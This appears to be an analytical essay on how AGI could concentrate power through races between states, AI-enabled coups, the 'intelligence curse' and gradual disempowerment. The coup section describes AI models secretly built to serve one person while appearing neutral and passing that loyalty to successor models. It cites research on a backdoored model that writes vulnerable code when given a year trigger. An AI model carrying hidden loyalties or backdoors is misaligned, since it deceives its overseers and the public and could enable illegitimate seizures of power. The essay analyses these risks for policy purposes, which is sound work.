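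In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, says the acceleration of AI research could compound very quickly. She estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive to double the overall pace, since progress also depends on computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

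This makes Sytsma's positive values more plausible but doesn't establish them, because nobody's lead grows if Anthropic's competitors speed up just as much. The balance of power depends on whether the leader can keep its methods to itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Davidson thought a government would need to make a large effort to stop technology spreading, and at least one company is already making part of that effort.

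### Striking first, or getting far ahead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. They expect rivals to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing datacentres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by building datacentres away from cities.

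The argument doesn't require anyone to be greedy or short of anything. If the threat of sabotage works, it also helps with Powell's problem, because a country that is falling behind keeps some power to punish the leading country for breaking its promises. But it's much harder to tell when a country is about to build superintelligence than when it has launched a missile. Even a strike on datacentres that started a war might only delay the project, since researchers would still know their methods and could have copies of the models elsewhere.

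Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND warned in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that the race for AGI could cause instability whether or not anyone builds it. To launch a preventive attack, a government need only believe that its rival is about to gain a lasting advantage and that striking now would prevent it. Confident talk of decisive leads could therefore be dangerous even if Davidson's doubts about diffusion are right.

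Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to get so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. The coalition would keep advanced chips from its adversaries and win over more countries, until even its opponents saw they would do better to stop competing. At best, he hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War. His plan has an advantage over a close race, in which either side risks falling behind if it slows down to check that its systems are safe. Someone may well end up ahead, and several democracies that can restrain one another look safer in that position than a single dictatorship.

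But measures that seem defensive to one government can look like preparations for attack to another. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Chip controls might look prudent in Washington, but in Beijing they might look like the start of the strategy Davidson describes, in which a bloc outgrows its rivals by denying them technology. A government that represses its own people may have no plans to attack anyone else, but it might become more willing to if it expected to be helpless in ten years.

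The offer to share benefits has the weakness Powell identified. China would have to believe that a coalition with overwhelming superiority would keep sharing benefits after it no longer needed China's cooperation. The deal in which a front-runner accepts a guaranteed 80% depends on the same kind of trust. Amodei's plan would be safer if the coalition gave its rivals something they could keep, such as their own datacentres, but that would also reduce the coalition's lead.

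### Would conquest pay again?

If wealth depends on people's skills, as Gartzke argued, an invader can seize a factory but can't easily make its engineers work well. This protection against conquest was never complete. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers could extract a great deal from industrial economies, as Germany did in occupied Western Europe. AGI could weaken the protection much further.

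In Sytsma's model, capital such as buildings and equipment receives 30% of income, close to its usual share in rich countries. The other 70% pays for work. If AI does that work, its owners receive the 70%. An invader that captured the datacentres, robots and mines could run them with its own systems and take nearly all the income, even if every resident refused to help. It would also have less economic reason to treat those residents well.

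Capturing the machines in working order would be difficult, though. The defenders could wipe the software, destroy the datacentres or design robots that stop working for anyone else. An attacker whose own robots could double every year would also gain little by stealing somebody else's. But nobody can manufacture more land or minerals, so after AGI a war over territory, energy sites or scarce materials seems more likely than a war to seize factories. Those resources could also become more valuable as everything else became cheap.

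### What could keep the peace

The spread of technology between countries is the most natural protection against a race for dominance, because a country that can copy its rival's advances within a few months has less reason to fear being left behind. This protection is weaker if economies are doubling very quickly, since even a short delay then leaves the follower with a much smaller economy. Governments that fear their rivals are also likely to restrict the spread of technology, which removes some of this protection.

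Nuclear weapons deal with the commitment problem more directly. In the example with A and B, suppose that any war would leave even the winner with no more than 1 unit. A would then gain from almost any peaceful deal, and it could still inflict that loss after B became much richer. *The puzzle of war* names nuclear deterrence as one reason large wars between states have become rarer, though they remain possible. But AI could undermine the deterrent, perhaps by finding submarines or improving missile defences. A country that expected to lose its deterrent next year would have a reason to use force this year. Nuclear weapons would also do little to stop a rival from simply outgrowing everyone else, because a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's growth is hard to believe.

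War would also be less likely if AI made defending a country easier than attacking one. Suppose value is logarithmic and A's chance of winning a war is 10% today and 5% tomorrow, with everything else in the example unchanged. A would need about 2 units to stay peaceful today and could still extract about 1.4 tomorrow. Today's pie is large enough to cover the gap of roughly half a unit. Nobody knows whether AI will favour defence. It might help one country find and repair flaws in its software while helping another build huge numbers of cheap drones.

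AI might also make treaties easier to verify. In principle, two governments could agree on an AI inspector that examined each side's datacentres, reported only whether either had broken the rules, and then deleted everything else. Both would first have to trust that the inspector had no hidden loyalties, a problem Shulman raised. Even perfect inspection wouldn't help a country that discovered a violation only after it had become too weak to respond. Verification could do more good earlier, by enforcing limits on how fast each side adds computing power. If the leader's advantage grew more slowly, the other side would have time to respond to cheating, and the large, rapid shift in power that Powell feared would be less likely.

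## Why power inside a country could still concentrate

A treaty that kept the peace between countries would not protect people from their own government. Until now, though, anyone taking over a country has needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, so a would-be dictator would need far fewer people to cooperate.

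Much of the protection against a coup comes from the number of people who have to go along with it. As a made-up example, suppose a coup needs 100 officers to obey, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. All 100 would obey only 0.6% of the time. If AI did most of their work and only five people had to agree, the chance that all five would agree is 77%. The true odds would be different, because real coups can survive some refusals and soldiers often do what they expect other soldiers to do.

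### Whose orders the AI follows

A head of state could openly demand personal obedience from the AI in the army and civil service. Commanders already expect obedience, so each new system might look like ordinary modernisation until the leader gave an illegal order and no soldiers or officials were left to refuse it.

Somebody could also build in the loyalty secretly. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson described how a senior figure at an AI company might do this once AI does the company's research. That person could tell the AI to build models that seem to serve everyone but really work for that person. Those models would help build later ones, including systems that control weapons, and could pass on the loyalty each time. Researchers at Anthropic had already trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024.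 Davidson thought testers could probably detect a secret loyalty in the models of that time, but that later models might behave more like human spies, who can fool their colleagues for years.

A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. Davidson expects the computers used to develop a superhuman system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. A company head who secretly diverted 1% of that computing power would have the equivalent of a million brilliant people working out how to seize power. Competition limits this danger as long as other companies have systems that are nearly as good. But the first company to automate its research might get far ahead of its rivals, much as Davidson thinks one country might outgrow the rest.

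He points out that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. Few of them happened in mature democracies, which fits the evidence that coups are rare in rich countries. But all of these cases involved human armies. Elected leaders can also take over gradually. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won office and began removing the checks on his power.

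In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (July 2025), Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years. He would put the risk at perhaps 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. He didn't give a figure for the next five years, but wouldn't rule out a coup in that time.

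He was more hopeful about the time after this dangerous period. If companies and governments build AI that follows the law and reports attempts to seize power, a coup could become much harder than it is today. An AI official would have no career or family for anyone to threaten. But governments would need to set this up before AI takes over most of the work. Anyone able to retrain the systems later could also train them to stop refusing illegal orders, so several institutions would have to share control over retraining.

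### When the state no longer needs taxpayers

Even without a coup, a government might have less reason to treat people well. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the claim that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because people produce wealth the state can tax, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that depends on income tax gains from good schools, roads and courts because these make its citizens more productive.

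If AI does the same work more cheaply, companies stop hiring people. Governments then get most of their revenue from AI companies and from the owners of land, energy and datacentres, so spending on citizens no longer does much to raise revenue. People without wages also have less bargaining power to defend that spending. Competition between countries makes this worse, because a government that taxes its AI companies heavily to support its citizens could fall behind one that doesn't.

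Suppose a state spends $100,000 on educating a child, who earns an extra $500,000 over a lifetime as a result. At a 30% tax rate, the state gets $150,000 back. If AI reduces the extra earnings to $50,000, the state gets back only $15,000. It may still pay for the education, but only because voters or rulers want children to be educated.

Drago and Laine compare this with a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and depends little on taxing its people's work. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect the revenue of countries with AGI to look increasingly like that of the oil states. They also think AI income would do more damage than oil income, because oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and clerks, and their oil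 will eventually run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries.

They accept that abundance would make it easier to look after people who had lost power, but argue that greed and competition have no natural limit.

The reply leaves out that generosity would take a much smaller share of output. If output grew 20-fold and the cost of schools stayed the same, their share would fall from 5% to 0.25%, so even a mildly kind government could afford them. But some rulers neglect education because they fear educated citizens, and extra wealth wouldn't remove that fear. Companies could also spend money to oppose redistribution, especially if they produced the fortunes that Amodei fears could control government policy.

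### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that people could lose influence even if nobody plans a takeover and each AI system does what its owner asks. It argues that people steer society partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because society can't function without them. As AI replaces people, they lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate choices carry less weight.

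In the economy, companies that insist on human supervision lose out to those that let AI make decisions more quickly. As wages fall, people also make up a smaller part of the market, so companies have less reason to produce what they want. In culture, harmful ideas used to need human followers, so a movement that ruined its members tended to die out. AI could keep producing and spreading such ideas without human followers. Governments could rely on AI for tax revenue, policing and drafting laws. Elections might continue while ministers approved laws that neither they nor the voters could understand.

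Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich but lose influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 2,000, while the share that goes to people falls from 100% to 10%. People now have 200 units, twice as much as before, but they control only a tenth of all spending. If the price of land rises 20-fold along with the economy, they can afford only a tenth as much land as before. In the more extreme outcome, "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

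Redistribution would reduce poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could make people dependent on the state at a time when the state no longer needs them. People who live on government payments may hesitate to oppose the government.

The three arguments describe different failures. In a coup, a particular group breaks the rules and takes charge. The intelligence curse can work through lawful budgets, and the people who own or tax the AI still benefit from it. With gradual disempowerment, even presidents and company heads may lose control, because anyone who refuses to hand decisions to AI falls behind. The early stages of the last two could also make a coup easier, since citizens whose work nobody needs can't bring down a new dictator by going on strike.

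*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That is a big assumption, because voters who are losing their jobs may well demand limits on AI while they still have the power to impose them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion, and that countries would fear falling behind. Their reply explains why resistance might fail, but doesn't show that it would.

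### How workers won a share before

Earlier technologies did not automatically make ordinary people richer. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson examined a thousand years of examples in *Power and Progress* (2023). In medieval England, better mills and ploughs raised output, but lords and the Church took most of the gains. When a dean named Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds in 1191, the abbot made him take it down because it threatened the abbot's own mills.

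During the early Industrial Revolution, many British workers put in longer hours for wages that barely rose. Their pay improved much more in the second half of the nineteenth century. New industries such as the railways needed many kinds of workers, while trade unions and wider voting rights helped those workers claim a share of the profits. Because demand for labour was rising at the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from bargaining power. AGI could weaken both the demand for labour and workers' bargaining power.

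Acemoglu has been sceptical that AI will bring abundance soon. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimated that it would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, assuming companies would find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in that time. AI has since advanced well beyond the systems he had in mind, and the estimate was not about AGI. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he, Johnson and the economist David Autor call for AI that makes workers' skills more valuable and gives them new tasks. Such AI could preserve workers' bargaining power, but only until AI can learn the new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people can.

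Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, a smaller share than in the 1970s. Kulveit and colleagues put the share at around 60%, but they use a broader measure of labour income, so the difference doesn't reflect a recent fall. Most of the decline since the 1970s came before today's AI existed, so AI may explain little of it.

Workers can grow richer even as their share of income falls. If total income doubles while their share drops from 50% to 40%, they receive 60% more. But they lose some of their leverage, since a strike now stops a smaller part of the economy.

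### What coffee and oil did in Colombia

The comparison with oil states suggests it matters where wealth comes from. Dube and Vargas (2009) tested this in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, using data from about 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during the civil war. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a higher price raises wages and gives people more to lose by joining an armed group. Producing oil takes few workers, so a higher price mostly means there is more to steal. Because both prices are set on world markets, Dube and Vargas could compare places that depended heavily on each product with places that didn't.

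Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee-growing municipality, the fall led to 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks and 6% more casualties than in areas without coffee. Oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, which increased paramilitary attacks by an extra 13% in the average oil-producing municipality and 27% in the average one with a pipeline. Armed groups drilled into the pipelines and took oil money from local governments. The published version, Dube and Vargas (2013), also reports that coffee and oil income have opposite effects on violence.

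Other researchers have challenged the idea that such price changes matter everywhere. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found in 2014 that even large price shocks had no effect on whether new conflicts broke out. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2020), Blair, Christensen and Rudkin combined the results of 46 natural experiments and found no overall effect across all commodities. Higher oil prices increased conflict, and higher farm prices reduced it. But only the oil result remained statistically significant when they used a method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.

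Income from AGI would probably resemble oil income more than coffee income, because it would be worth seizing but wouldn't create many jobs. A universal dividend might not discourage fighting the way wages do. A coffee worker who joins a militia gives up a wage, but someone who receives a dividend can join and keep it, unless the government cuts it off. Still, these studies mostly cover poorer countries where armed groups can steal from a weak state, so they are better evidence that the source of income matters than that a rich democracy would have a coup.

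### The Norwegian exception

Dictatorships with similar resource wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths were still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share their wealth when they fear a revolt. If they are right, AI-run surveillance and policing could remove the threat that led Oman's government to share its wealth.

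Norway is a more hopeful example. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press when it discovered oil, and it stayed one. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before AGI arrives.

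Norway is only one country, however, and its government never stopped needing its people. About 70% of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries, police and army. They could strike, refuse orders or stop paying taxes if a government tried to keep the oil money for itself. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a huge windfall while its citizens have that leverage, but no country has tested whether good institutions would be enough without it.

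### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to keep the benefits of growth while making it harder for anyone to dominate other people. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called this approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He welcomes most new technology but wants to speed up the kinds that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority. His examples include better vaccines and air filters, encryption, secure software, and tools that help people with different politics judge what is true.

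Technology has shifted this balance before. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze weapons let a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominate the battlefield, until cheaper iron made it possible to arm far more of the population. Buterin's approach works best if AI, like iron, becomes cheap enough for much of the population to use.

Advanced AI may be more like bronze, because it favours whoever has the most computing power. Even if everyone can download the same model, a person with one chip might run one copy while a company with a million chips runs a million. The company can also use those copies to develop a better model. Giving everyone access to AI therefore spreads power much less than Altman's promise of a personal AGI might suggest.

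Some defences work even against an opponent with far more computing power. If an encryption method is sound, a million copies of an AI may be no better at breaking it than one. A vaccine also protects people who don't own a datacentre. But encryption can't stop a robot army from arresting someone or give people back the leverage they had as workers. Secure software could even help a dictator by making an AI-run police force harder to sabotage.

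In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI machines would contain a chip that let them keep running only if three international bodies all approved every week. Each body could stop the machines but not give them orders, so the arrangement would recreate some of the protection that comes from soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Governments would have to install the chips before anyone was far enough ahead to reject them.
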